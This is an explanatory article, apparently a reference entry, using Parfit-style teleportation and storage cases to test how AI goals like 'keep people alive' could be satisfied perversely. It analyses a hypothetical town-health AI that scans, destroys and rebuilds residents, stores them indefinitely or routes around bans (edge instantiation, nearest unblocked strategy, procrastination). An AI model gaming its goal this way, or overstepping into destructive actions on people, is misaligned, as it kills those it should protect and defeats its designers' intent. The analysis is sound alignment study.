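# Teleportation, duplication and disassembly cases as tests of goals to preserve people

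## Goals, optimizers and what makes someone the same person

Teleportation, duplication and disassembly cases are thought experiments about personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. In most of them, a machine records the structure of a person's body, that body dies or is taken apart, and a living body just like it exists at the end. The philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to find out what people believe about their own survival. The same cases can test goals that people might give to a very capable AI system. Depending on how designers write down the goal "keep people alive", it may require only that people of a certain description are alive, even though it sounds like an instruction to protect particular people. The system could then carry out the goal by killing someone and building a replacement.

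Suppose a town of 5,000 people puts an AI system in charge of public health and tells it to keep the residents alive for ten years. At first the system orders vaccines and schedules operations. Later it gains the use of machines that record the state of every cell in a human body, destroying the body in the process, and then assemble a living human being from the record. The system now plans to scan the residents, destroy them, and rebuild them all before the ten years are up. On the last day, 5,000 people with the residents' faces and memories are walking around the town. Hardly anyone who gave the instruction would have accepted this plan beforehand. But whether the system has failed depends on what exactly its task was.

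### Goals over outcomes and goals over histories

A system of this kind is an optimizer, which searches the available plans for the one that scores highest on its goal. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991), which aims to ground the goals of AI planning programs in decision theory, notes that the outcome of a plan could be its final state or the entire history of states over the agent's lifetime. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes achievement goals, which must be true in the final state, from maintenance goals, which must be true in every state the agent passes through. The plan to scan, destroy and rebuild the town satisfies the achievement goal "someone matching each resident is alive on the last day." It fails the maintenance goal "someone matching each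 resident is alive at every moment" if there is any moment when a resident exists only as a record.

A maintenance goal still sets a condition that applies to each moment separately. A goal over histories can also depend on how one moment led to the next, for instance by requiring that the body a resident has in June grew out of the body she had in May. Two histories may both meet the condition at every moment but differ in whether this link holds, so a designer who cares about the link has to include it in the goal.

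Wellman and Doyle point out that a goal only divides the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it gives a planner no basis for choosing among plans that succeed. In their example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. The outcomes that satisfy this goal differ in how long the monkey took to get the bananas, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel along the way, but the goal does not rank them. In decision theory, an agent is indifferent between two outcomes when it considers each at least as desirable as the other. If its goal concerns only who is alive on the last day, the town's system is indifferent in this sense between 5,000 residents who lived through the ten years and 5,000 copies made in the final week.

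Something outside the goal then has to break the tie, and the obvious candidate is cost. Planners commonly carry a resource goal as well, such as minimizing fuel or time. Let G be 1 if a plan achieves the main goal and 0 if it does not, let C be the plan's cost, and let k be some small positive weight:

score = G − kC

Two plans that both achieve the goal have G = 1 and differ only in cost, so the optimizer picks the one with the lower cost, however small k is. Reducing the weight on cost therefore does not protect the residents. Nothing in this goal counts against rebuilding people instead of looking after them. Whether rebuilding would actually cost less depends on energy and equipment, which a later section works out.

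Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because G becomes the probability that the plan succeeds. An elderly resident might die before the ten years are up. If stored scans and a reliable assembler made failure less likely than ordinary medicine does, the optimizer could choose replacement even if it cost more.

### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page last edited in 2016, that we should expect such plans rather than treat them as rare exceptions. Edge instantiation is the tendency for the plan that scores highest on a stated goal to be one that the person who set the goal would reject as extreme.

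His example comes from the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workshop. The owner adds a rule that the agent may not move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent stays within that limit by building smaller agents, which build further agents that flood the workshop again. This second failure illustrates the nearest unblocked strategy, the plan an optimizer turns to when someone forbids a bad one. It is often nearly the same plan in a form the ban doesn't cover.

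A natural repair is to score the agent 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that it gains nothing from adding more. Yudkowsky replies that the agent cannot be certain of success. Adding four buckets and leaving might make it 99.9% sure that the cauldron will be full. Building a crowd of helpers to keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks down or something removes the water, could raise that figure to 99.99%, so the extreme plan still has the higher expected score. Under a pass/fail goal, the agent still gains from making success more certain, and the same would be true if the goal were about survival.

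Yudkowsky also considers an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room meets that threshold too. And if even one step inside the agent ranks candidate plans by its own measure (in his example, the step is designed to minimize its use of disk space), the flood may be the first plan that step produces.

Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general explanation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. In the town case, the instruction did not constrain what happened to the residents' bodies between the first day and the last.

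According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a companion wiki page, forbidding bad plans as they come to light leads an agent to similar bad plans when three conditions hold. The agent chooses plans by their consequences, so its reasons for choosing a forbidden plan also favour similar ones. The domain is too rich for anyone to list all those similar plans, and the designers have not specified everything they value. A ban on the centre square works in ideal tic-tac-toe because one can inspect every other square, but no one can inspect everything a machine could do to a human body. For example, a ban on scanners that kill would still allow a harmless scan followed by a separate death.

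How far this applies to AI systems that people will actually build is disputed. In the comments on the Arbital page, someone addressed in the reply as Paul objects that a system told to maximize something, minus a list of exceptions, is unworkable for many reasons, and that sensible researchers will mostly work on designs without an explicitly defined goal. The reply is that advanced agents will probably maximize something over a rich space of options at some point, even in designs that seem to avoid it. Neither side offers an experiment, and Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis. If Paul is right, cases like the town still show what a stated goal permits, but they are a much weaker guide to what an AI would do.

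### Exactly alike, or one and the same

The residents and their copies are the same in one sense and perhaps not in another. Parfit explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. If someone paints a white ball red, it is still numerically identical to the earlier ball, because it is the same ball, but it is no longer qualitatively identical to it. People confuse the two senses when they say that someone whose character has changed is "not the same person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry explains that anyone who says this assumes that the person existed before the change and still exists.

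A replica is a living human built from a scan to match a particular person, so it is qualitatively identical to that person, or close to it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is numerically identical to that person, and no ordinary test will settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what it takes for a person to persist from how anyone finds out who is who. A court may rightly conclude from matching fingerprints that you are the criminal, but having your fingerprints is not what makes someone you. A replica has the same fingerprints and the same memories. Asking it would not help, since, as Parfit observes in *The Unimportance of Identity*, anyone exactly like him would be inclined to believe that he was Parfit. A system that checked on the town's residents by such methods would find all 5,000 of them present.

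Three ideas about what identity over time might involve will come up repeatedly.

Bodily continuity holds when a body follows an unbroken path through space and time, and its existence at each point is partly caused by its existence just before. Parfit thinks a better version requires that enough of the brain continue to exist to be the brain of a living person, without branching into two.

Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. A woman of sixty may remember hardly a day of being twenty and still be linked to her younger self through all the days between. People who base personal identity on this continuity disagree about what must cause it. Some require the normal cause, which involves the continued existence of the brain, while others accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all.

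On a further fact view, a person's identity over time is a fact beyond bodily and psychological continuity. Some people who hold such a view believe in souls, but Parfit reserves the name "Further Fact View" for the version that denies that people exist separately from their brains, bodies and experiences.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have accepted some psychological view. They disagree about which mental features must carry over and whether something physical must carry them. A designer who writes "the same person" into a goal has therefore not specified what the system should check.

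### Four candidate goals

A designer can write the condition out instead. Let P be the list of people alive now and T a fixed date. Let match(p, x) mean that x is like p in body and mind, allowing for the changes ordinary life would bring by then. Without that allowance, x would need a body exactly like p's today, so every child who grew up would fail the test and a new copy made from an old scan would pass.

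- The headcount goal: make N(T) as large as possible, where N(T) is the number of human beings living at T.
- The likeness goal: for every p in P, there is some x living at T such that match(p, x).
- The unbroken-life goal: for every p in P and every moment t from now until T, there is some x living at t such that match(p, x).
- The history goal: for every p in P, p's living body at T came from p's present body by processes on a permitted list K, and by no others.

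The names are this reference's own labels, and each of the five cases that follow will go through all four goals.

The headcount goal does not depend on the list P. A newborn raises the score as much as a survivor does, and the score has no upper limit, as in the cauldron example, where every extra bucket was rewarded. The likeness goal does depend on who is on the list, but it requires only that someone qualitatively identical to each of them exist at a single date. The unbroken-life goal requires this at every moment, but "some x" can be a different body from one moment to the next.

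The history goal is the only one of the four that concerns where a body came from, and it is the closest to bodily continuity. It also leaves out match altogether. If K includes natural illness, a resident who loses all her memories to a disease still satisfies it, provided that her body is alive. Nearly everything depends on what the designers put in K, and a careless entry could let the scanner back in. Still, a list of permitted processes has the general form that Arbital recommends, in which an AI works inside a set of approved strategies rather than in the space of all strategies minus some bans. (How an AI might learn such a set from examples, by way of what alignment researchers call a conservative concept, comes later.)

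The last three goals are pass/fail for each person, so they do not specify what the system should do when it cannot succeed for everyone. Wellman and Doyle observe that a goal alone gives a planner no guidance in that situation. The simplest remedy is to score a plan by the number of people on the list for whom the condition holds, or by the expected number when the result is uncertain.

All the cases assume that machines can scan a human body finely enough, and assemble one accurately enough, to produce a living copy of a particular person. No such machines exist. The copies are flesh and blood, not computer simulations.

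Some philosophers distrust such examples. Parfit quotes W. V. Quine's worry that using them assumes words have a logical force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Parfit answers that we react strongly to the cases, and that our reactions reveal what we believe about ourselves. The worry applies less when we test goals, because the test is whether a written condition holds in the imagined outcome, and we can often tell that without deciding how the word "person" applies. There is also a practical reason to test goals before the machines exist. Yudkowsky warns that an agent with few options may behave as its designers intended, and may turn to an extreme plan only once it gains the means. The town's system would have looked entirely safe while vaccines and operations were its only options.

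## Destroyed here and rebuilt there at once

In the simplest of the five cases, from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines travelling to Mars using a machine called the Teletransporter instead of spending several weeks on a spaceship. He steps in, presses a green button and loses consciousness. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record reaches Mars by radio three minutes later, and a second machine there uses new matter to build a brain and body exactly like his. About an hour after he pressed the button, a man wakes up on Mars who seems to remember pressing it and even has the cut on his upper lip from that morning's shave.

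Before pressing the button, Parfit's traveller reminds himself that his wife has often made the trip and is fine. This should not reassure him much, since a replica of her would be just as healthy and would seem to remember all her trips.

### The trip under each goal

Suppose the town's AI system has to get one resident, an engineer, to a job on Mars. It can book her a place on the ship or send her through the machine. The date T is a year after her arrival.

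Under the headcount goal, the system has no reason to prefer the ship, because either plan ends with one living human being on Mars at T. It has no reason under the likeness goal either, since someone on Mars matches the engineer whichever plan is used. Any small difference in cost or risk therefore decides the choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship loses one passenger in 1,000 and the machine fails once in 10,000. The chance that a matching person reaches Mars is then 0.999 by ship and 0.9999 by machine, so under both goals the system sends her to the scanner. It would do this for a gain of nine in 10,000 even if everyone in the town regarded scanning as killing.

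The trip fails the unbroken-life goal only because there is a period when the engineer exists only as a record. The death of her old body affects the result only by starting this gap. A faster machine would shorten the gap, and a machine that completed the replica before destroying the original would remove it, as in a later case.

The trip fails the history goal because of the process it uses, and it would fail even if it took no time. The machine built the body on Mars from a record and fresh matter, and scanning and assembling are not on the permitted list K unless the designers put them there. So even if the engineer does wake up on Mars, her living body there did not come from her present body by permitted processes. The goal is easier to apply because the result does not depend on who is right about personal identity. But if she would have survived the machine, the system has needlessly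 made her spend weeks on a more dangerous ship.

Designers would also need to name the machine carefully. *Teletransportation, Replication and Mereology* (2024) criticizes Alexey Kardash and Konstantin Morozov, who hold that the traveller dies, for calling replication "teletransportation". The paper uses "replication" to mean making a perfect copy of an object from suitable matter, which is what Parfit's machine does. If K had an entry for "teletransportation", a system could use any device with that name.

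### Whether the traveller survives

The usual argument for survival starts from psychological continuity, which Parfit defines as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Connectedness is strong if the number of direct connections over any day, such as memories of experiences or intentions carried out, is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. On the psychological account, a later person is the earlier one if they are continuous in this sense, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched into two people. The man on Mars easily has enough connections to the man who pressed the button, and nobody else is continuous with the man who pressed it, so whether they are the same person depends on whether the continuity has the right kind of cause.

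Some causes seem to be the wrong kind. Parfit imagines a climber who falls and is knocked unconscious just after his companion shouts something. The companion later tells him what he shouted, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but he isn't remembering it, because his impression comes from what his companion told him. The traveller's memories also reached Mars through a report, although a far more detailed one.

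Parfit's reply uses artificial eyes. A lens and a small computer might send the optic nerve the same signals as a natural eye. Someone could insist that the user does not really see, since seeing must have its normal cause. The user would still know what was in front of her and enjoy the view. Continuity with an unusual but reliable cause is likewise as good as the ordinary kind, Parfit argues, whether or not it amounts to identity. (His larger claim, that identity is not what matters, belongs with the case of the traveller copied first and then killed.)

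In *You Survive Teletransportation*, Hidalgo makes a similar point with antibiotics. When they were new, they were an abnormal way to survive an infection, but it would have been absurd to say that the patients they cured had not really survived. The comparison shows that a cause can be unusual without being the wrong kind, but it does not show that a person can survive losing her brain, because patients on antibiotics keep theirs.

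Hidalgo's main argument is that ordinary life already replaces the matter in our bodies, as the machine does, but more slowly. He cites an estimate that the cells in an adult body are seven to ten years old on average. Certain intestinal cells last about five days, while muscle cells in the ribs might last over 15 years. He thinks it reasonable to guess that virtually all of our atoms change every few years, though he grants that scientists are unsure how much the brain renews its cells.

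Hidalgo then compares two year-long trips to Titan, a moon of Saturn. In the first, the traveller goes by ship and lies in a coma while her metabolism replaces all her atoms (the example assumes that a year is long enough). In the second, she is also in a coma, but in a faulty teletransporter, where the scanner takes her apart bit by bit while a second machine on Titan builds her body at the same pace. After six months, either traveller might be 70% new matter, and he finds no percentage at which change turns into replacement. Someone may object that only the traveller on the ship keeps her capacity for consciousness. He replies by adding a drug that removes this capacity until she arrives, and says that she surely still survives.

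I find the argument persuasive about speed and about consciousness, but the two trips differ in another way.

On the ship, one living organism takes in the new matter and uses it. In the faulty machine, one body falls apart on Earth while separate parts accumulate on Titan, and there may be months when neither the body nor the parts are alive. Hidalgo replies that a person whose severed limb is reattached has survived being in two places, and that a tuxedo still exists while part of it is at the cleaner's. But neither example includes a period when a living thing stops being alive, since the patient lives throughout and a tuxedo is not an organism.

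Hidalgo is also willing to drop the causal link altogether. Suppose the signal to Titan is lost, and at that instant a scientist next door, who is making a new person out of stored scans, produces someone exactly like the traveller by coincidence. Hidalgo thinks that anyone who accepts survival in the ordinary trip should accept it here too. A reader could instead take this as a reason to doubt the ordinary trip. The likeness goal also treats the two cases alike, because it does not depend on how the match came about.

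Animalists hold that each of us is a living animal and that the traveller therefore dies. *Persons, Animals* credits the philosopher Eric Olson with an influential defence of this approach, on which a person continues to exist if and only if processes such as her metabolism, circulation and digestion continue. The scanner ends all of these processes, and the machine on Mars starts new ones in a new animal.

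One argument for animalism is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the too-many-thinkers objection. The human animal in your chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If you are something else, which could go to Mars by radio while the animal died, then two thinkers in the chair are having the same thoughts, and you could hardly know which one you were. It is simpler to say that you are the animal. According to *Self*, an overview of the subject, such considerations are relevant because we should judge accounts of identity by what they imply about our nature in general as well as about particular cases.

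Transplants cause the most trouble for animalists. Suppose surgeons move the thinking part of your brain into another body, and your original body goes on breathing. Most people feel that you went with your thoughts, but on the biological approach you stayed with the breathing body. An animalist can reply that this feeling reflects what we care about, namely our memories and plans, which may not determine where we are. The same reply applies to the replica, which could have everything the engineer values about herself and still not be her.

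Believers in resurrection have faced a version of this dispute. Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial because they think that if their bodies were burnt and the ashes scattered, even God could create only a replica of them.

The view that survival depends on a further fact is appealing because of examples like one that Hidalgo adapts from an earlier paper. You learn that someone will be tortured tomorrow. Then you learn that this person has a body and mind extremely similar to yours, which alarms you a little more. Then you learn that the person will be you. Your alarm rises sharply at the last step, so you apparently believe that being you involves more than being like you. An animalist could explain the rise just as well, since the news also tells you which body will suffer. On the further fact view, though, nothing about bodies or minds settles whether the engineer survives the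 trip, and she might live or die with no observable difference.

Parfit describes a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. If the rules do not cover revival, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even if we know all the facts. Parfit calls such a question empty. If a person's existence just involves a brain, a body and a series of connected events, the question of whether the traveller survived could be empty too. Someone who believes that identity is a further fact beyond these will answer that nobody about to press the button can think of it this way, because either she will wake up or she won't. Parfit thinks this conviction, however strong, is one of several false beliefs we hold about ourselves.

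### What philosophers answer

Professional philosophers disagree about this case. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take an online survey in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the item as "Teletransporter (new matter): death or survival?" Excluding those who skipped it or did not know the issue well enough, 40.1% (631) accepted or leaned toward death and 35.2% (555) survival. About a quarter gave another answer.

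Respondents also gave their views on personal identity. A psychological view was the most popular at 43.7% (705 people), ahead of a biological view at 19.1% and a further-fact view at 14.9%. So at least 150 people who favoured a psychological view did not choose survival, though some of them may have skipped the teletransporter question. This would make sense if many of them think the brain has to carry the mind.

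The apparent move toward "death" between the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys may not reflect a change of opinion. *Who Are You?*, a blog post about the first survey, in 2009, gives 36.1% for survival, 31.1% for death and 32.6% for other answers, among 931 philosophers. The 2020 survey covered a much broader group, and its main figures no longer counted skipped questions as "other". When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments across the two years, the teletransporter question was not among the ten with the largest swings, all of which were at least 3.1 percentage points.

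The question is also very short. The blog post points out that respondents had to fill in the story themselves, so they may not all have imagined the same machine. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,430 placed themselves in the analytic tradition of philosophy, so their answers are a poor guide to what the people of a town would agree to.

### Writing a goal while experts disagree

Whoever writes the goal cannot wait for philosophers to agree. The likeness goal treats the trip as survival and the history goal rules it out, so choosing either one means taking a side in practice, though a writer who doesn't want to do that can hedge.

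One way to hedge is to put a probability on survival. Let q be the author's probability that the engineer herself wakes up if the machine works, let m be the chance that the machine fails, and let s be the chance that the ship is lost. The machine gives her the better chance of surviving only if

q(1 − m) > 1 − s

With the invented figures from before, the machine is the better choice only if q exceeds about 0.9991, so an author who was 95% sure that travellers survive would still book the ship. If the ship lost nine passengers in ten, the machine would be the better choice at any q above about 0.1. The survey percentages cannot simply be used as q, because they show how many people hold each view and not whose arguments are better. If Parfit is right that the question can be empty, there is no hidden fact for q to measure, and the author has to decide what she wants to protect.

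The author can hedge more cautiously, without using probabilities, by requiring a plan to satisfy all the leading accounts at once, so that the same organism arrives with the same brain and a continuous mind. Travel by ship meets this requirement, but the machine does not. The requirement amounts to the history goal with match added back in. It works well as long as some plan passes, but offers no guidance when none does.

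### An agent that chooses for itself

Software can already go through something like Parfit's machine, because people can copy a program to a new computer and delete it from the old one. Orseau (2014), in *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, works out what an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would choose if it had this option. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. The value of action a after a history h of actions and observations is

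V(h, a) = Σₒ μ(o | h, a) [r(o) + γV(h, a, o)]

Here μ(o | h, a) is the probability that observation o comes next, r(o) is the reward it brings, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Using the formula means assuming that the next observation is the agent's own. If something can copy or delete the agent, it is no longer obvious which observations are the agent's.

Orseau's companion paper, *The Multi-slot Framework*, places agents in numbered slots, each of which works like a computer. At every step the agents act, the environment copies or deletes them, and the remaining agents receive observations. Agents do not learn their slot numbers unless an observation reveals them. The paper lists many mathematically permissible ways to define an agent's future, including the observations of all its copies, those arriving in slot 1, and those arriving at step t in the slot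 whose number is the t-th prime.

Two kinds of agent matter most. A copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies, giving equal weight to each copy made at a given step. Orseau calls it a "contentist", because its identity lies in its information. A slot-centred agent, or "locationist", counts only the rewards that arrive in a particular slot.

In the first experiment, an agent that stays in its slot receives reward R′, and an agent that agrees to move to another slot receives R. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is greater than R′. The slot-centred agent stays whenever R′ is above zero, however large R is, because it values only rewards received in its own slot.

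The second experiment has the environment make the copy first and delete the original one step later. The original receives nothing in the meantime. For the copy-centred agent, refusing every time is worth R′/(1 − γ). Accepting every time is worth only R/(2 − γ), because at each step half the weight goes to an agent that gets no reward and then disappears. It therefore accepts only if

R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

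With γ = 0.9, R must be more than 11 times R′, and with γ = 0.99, more than 101 times. Keeping the doomed original in existence for a single step greatly changes the ratio needed to justify the trip, though the slot-centred agent still refuses to take it.

Orseau also tests AIXI, an ideal learning agent devised by computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which has no special rule about copies. After suitable experience, it chooses whichever option gives more reward in both experiments. It never expects deletion, because any agent still there to choose has come through every earlier trip. Its confidence has the same weakness as the traveller's confidence about his wife.

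Suppose a slot-centred agent has to learn how its world works, and moving and staying bring the same reward. If someone forces the agent to follow a fixed policy for long enough, it will keep to that policy for ever, even if the policy is to teleport. The agent considers only possible worlds in which it has always been in its own slot, so whatever it has done so far looks safe and anything new might make it lose its identity.

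These theorems are about idealized agents that do not interact, and nobody has tested them on a working system. But a goal about other people needs the same kind of definition. Under the likeness goal, a system treats the residents much as a copy-centred agent treats itself. The history goal has no exact counterpart among these agents, because it follows a body rather than a location. Under that goal the engineer may take the ship to Mars, whereas a slot-centred agent would refuse to go anywhere.

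An agent's future can also be a matter of degree. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, derives a weight for how much someone in mental state a should value what happens to a mind in state b. The weight is roughly proportional to

2^(−K(b | a))

where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b when given a. A replica's mind is so close to the traveller's that the program is very short, and the weight is high whether or not the old body survives. Other people with similar minds get some weight as well, so a goal built on this formula would blur the line between saving the engineer and saving someone like her.

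None of these formulas can establish whether the engineer will survive. Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, discusses a related theory by the physicist Markus Müller that calculates the likelihoods of an agent's next state from its present one. Physically separate copies of the same state are equivalent in this calculation. In a revision of August 2026, Sienicki withdrew the conclusions about personal identity he had drawn from the theory, because this equivalence does not make two copies numerically the same person. Similarly, the copy-centred agent accepts the trip only because Orseau's definition counts its copies' rewards as its own.

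## Taken apart now and rebuilt later

Parfit's traveller woke up about an hour after he pressed the button, but a machine that can send a record to Mars could also keep it for ten years. Suppose the town's AI system scans all 5,000 residents in the first month, destroying their bodies, and stores the records. It builds replicas only when its goal requires them. Until then, nobody in the town needs food, heating or a doctor. Suppose also that storing the records costs less than looking after living people.

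The headcount and likeness goals only have to be met on date T, so the system can leave the town empty until the final week and take everyone apart again the day after T. The headcount goal doesn't require the replicas to resemble the residents, so 5,000 copies of whichever person is easiest to build would satisfy it.

The likeness goal has an odd consequence for children. If the system scans a girl at six and rebuilds her ten years later, she is still six, but "match" allows for the changes ordinary life would have brought by T. She passes if the designers meant those changes to be optional. If they meant them to be required, the system must first edit her record to add ten years of growth and memories of a school she never attended.

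The unbroken-life and history goals exclude this plan for the same reasons that they exclude the trip to Mars.

We would also expect a capable planner to leave the work until the last week. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study agents that must take a costly action a certain number of times within a fixed number of steps. They find that an agent tends to put these actions off.

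### Postponing without end

A fixed date can be inconvenient because, if the system stored the residents to get them through an epidemic, T might fall in the middle of it. A designer could drop the date and require only that the system eventually rebuild everyone. But however long the system waited, it would not violate that requirement, because it could still rebuild them later.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) contains a small example of the problem. A system has two states, 0 and 1, and chooses its next state at each step. Its task is to reach state 1 eventually. Let state 0 stand for "in storage" and state 1 for "rebuilt". The best score available from storage is always 1, because the system can always move to state 1 at the next step. Waiting never lowers this value, so a system that picks any action with the highest value may stay in storage for ever and score 0. The paper's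 remedy is a policy that gets the best score in the least time. Without some such addition, rebuilding now and waiting have the same value, so any saving from storage makes waiting the preferred choice.

A more careful agent would check that the job will get done, but checking can fail too. Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2013 technical report, *The procrastination paradox*, and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. If it does nothing now, it will face the same choice at the next step, running the same program. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so it decides it can wait. The later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the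 button. If pressing the button means rebuilding the town, the system concludes every year that the residents will return but never takes them out of storage.

The trouble comes from how far the agent trusts itself. In the formal version, the agent departs from a default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. To rely on its successor's proofs, it needs an axiom that whatever the successor can prove is true. If both use the same theory, that theory then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that waiting is harmless. An agent that reasons in standard set theory, without the extra axiom, cannot prove that waiting is harmless, so it takes the default action and presses the button. But it also cannot justify obviously safe changes to its own program, a problem Fallenstein and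 Soares call the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

They discuss two partial solutions. The first gives the agent a stack of theories, each of which can prove the one below it sound. An agent that started seven levels up could put off pressing the button at most seven times. The second allows an endless series of theories, each of which implies that the next is sound, but only for claims that some finite run of events would refute if they were false. One of their examples is the claim that the AI does not destroy the world up to a given time. "Everyone is back by year ten" also qualifies, but "Everyone will be back eventually" does not, because no finite wait can refute it.

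Fallenstein and Soares call a fully satisfying solution an open problem. A workshop report, *Vingean Reflection*, describes two designs that avoid both the procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but one has to modify itself at every step and the other trusts an exact copy of itself on only some of its goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses expected utility instead of proofs. One of its theorems assumes that an agent expects its later choice to achieve at least the best value available, an expectation that is false for an agent that always waits.

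*LePlanner* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a controller that plans only five blocks of action ahead, so this kind of behaviour does not require an endless future, which no real machine has. The original objective scored a plan by its predicted distance from the goal at the end of the fifth block. With the goal one block away, a plan that arrived at once and a plan that crept toward it for all five blocks both scored 0.0140. Each time the controller replanned, the five blocks started again, and it settled too far from the goal to count as a success. Giving it four times as many steps changed nothing. A new objective that took arrival time into account favoured the prompt plan by a factor of 4.8. The town's system could drift in the same way if its ten years restarted at every annual review.

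Discounting, which makes later rewards and costs count for less, does not reliably solve the problem. It makes rebuilding the town next year worth less than rebuilding it now, but it also shrinks later costs. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent can reach its goal in five moves that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or wander for ever at a cost of 1 per move. If the weight given to each move's cost is nine-tenths of the weight given to the one before, reaching the goal costs about 11.4 and wandering for ever costs 10, so the agent never reaches the goal.

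### The date an optimizer would choose

A small calculation shows how the saving and the risk of losing a scan interact. Let s be the saving from keeping one resident in storage for a year, and r the chance that the system loses her record during that year. Let V be the value the optimizer places on rebuilding her, and L a penalty for losing the record. Rebuilding her now is worth V. Waiting one year and then rebuilding her is worth

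s + (1 − r)V − rL

so the optimizer waits if

s > r(V + L)

This condition does not depend on the date, so if waiting is the better choice in the first year, it is still the better choice after 300 years. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) reaches a similar result about human decisions. When a deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment, someone who initially prefers delay will keep preferring it unless their own state changes.

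Suppose s is 1, V is 500, r is 0.001 and there is no penalty. The right-hand side is 0.5, so the optimizer waits. With a ten-year deadline, it rebuilds everyone on the last day, when it can expect to have lost about 1% of the records, or 50 people. Without a deadline, it never rebuilds anyone, and after 1,000 years it has probably lost about 63% of the records. Unlike the agent with the button, this optimizer is acting correctly by its own standards, because leaving a resident in storage until her record disappears saves 1,000 on average, while rebuilding her is worth only 500.

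If r is zero, rebuilding her after n years is worth 500 + n, so a later date is always better and there is no best date.

A penalty of 1,000 for losing a record raises the right-hand side to 1.5, and the optimizer rebuilds everyone at once. But it could also keep a second copy of each record somewhere else. If the two copies fail independently and the system replaces a lost one at the end of each year, the yearly chance of losing both is one in a million. The right-hand side drops to 0.0015, and as long as the second copy costs almost nothing, the optimizer goes back to waiting. This is the nearest unblocked strategy again. The penalty protects the records without bringing anyone back sooner. (Broader penalties on irreversible change come up later, among the written rules.)

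| | Must rebuild by year ten | Must rebuild eventually |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of loss | Last day | No best date |
| Risk of 0.001, no penalty | Last day | Never |
| Risk of 0.001, penalty of 1,000 | At once | At once |
| Same penalty, two records | Last day | Never |

The calculation leaves out ordinary deaths. If the system rebuilds a resident in year one, she could die of a heart attack in year nine, so a ten-year deadline gives the optimizer another reason to keep her in storage.

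### Operations that stop the blood

The obvious fix is to forbid any interruption of life, as the unbroken-life goal does, but doctors deliberately interrupt some life processes as part of treatment.

General anaesthesia interrupts consciousness, but the patient's blood keeps circulating and, except at very deep levels, her brain remains electrically active. A ban on gaps in consciousness would forbid anaesthesia and dreamless sleep, but a ban on gaps in life would not.

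Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest goes much further. Surgeons use it to repair the aortic arch, the curved part of the body's main artery, where vessels branch off to the brain. They cool the patient, stop her circulation so that they can work without blood in the way, and then warm her again. Cooling protects the brain by reducing its need for oxygen, which falls by about 6–7% for each degree between 37°C and 27°C, according to *Neurological complications post aortic arch surgery*. *Predictors of Outcomes after Correction of Acute Type A Aortic Dissection* recounts that in 1975 Randall Griepp and colleagues described four patients who came through such operations with temperatures in the oesophagus as low as 14°C.

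Deep hypothermia now means a temperature between 14.1°C and 20°C. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* estimates that the circulation can safely stop for 20–30 minutes in this range, while *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* puts the limit at 30–40 minutes.

Some patients' brains remain electrically active during these operations. At 20°C, 75–88% of patients do not reach electrical silence on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. One study found that patients had to be cooled to 12.7°C for more than 95% of them to reach it.

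Most patients recover, but the operations are dangerous. In one series of patients cooled to 15–20°C, 2.3% had a stroke and 10.4% died within 30 days. Many such patients arrive with a torn aorta, so arrest alone cannot explain the deaths. *Cerebral Perfusion and Neuromonitoring during Complex Aortic Arch Surgery* gives stroke rates of 2–8% and notes that brain scans often reveal new damage without obvious symptoms. However, a 2018 study described in *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* found that long-term survival and quality of life after hypothermic arrest were similar to those after coronary surgery without it. In that study, 77% of the patients had undergone deep hypothermia.

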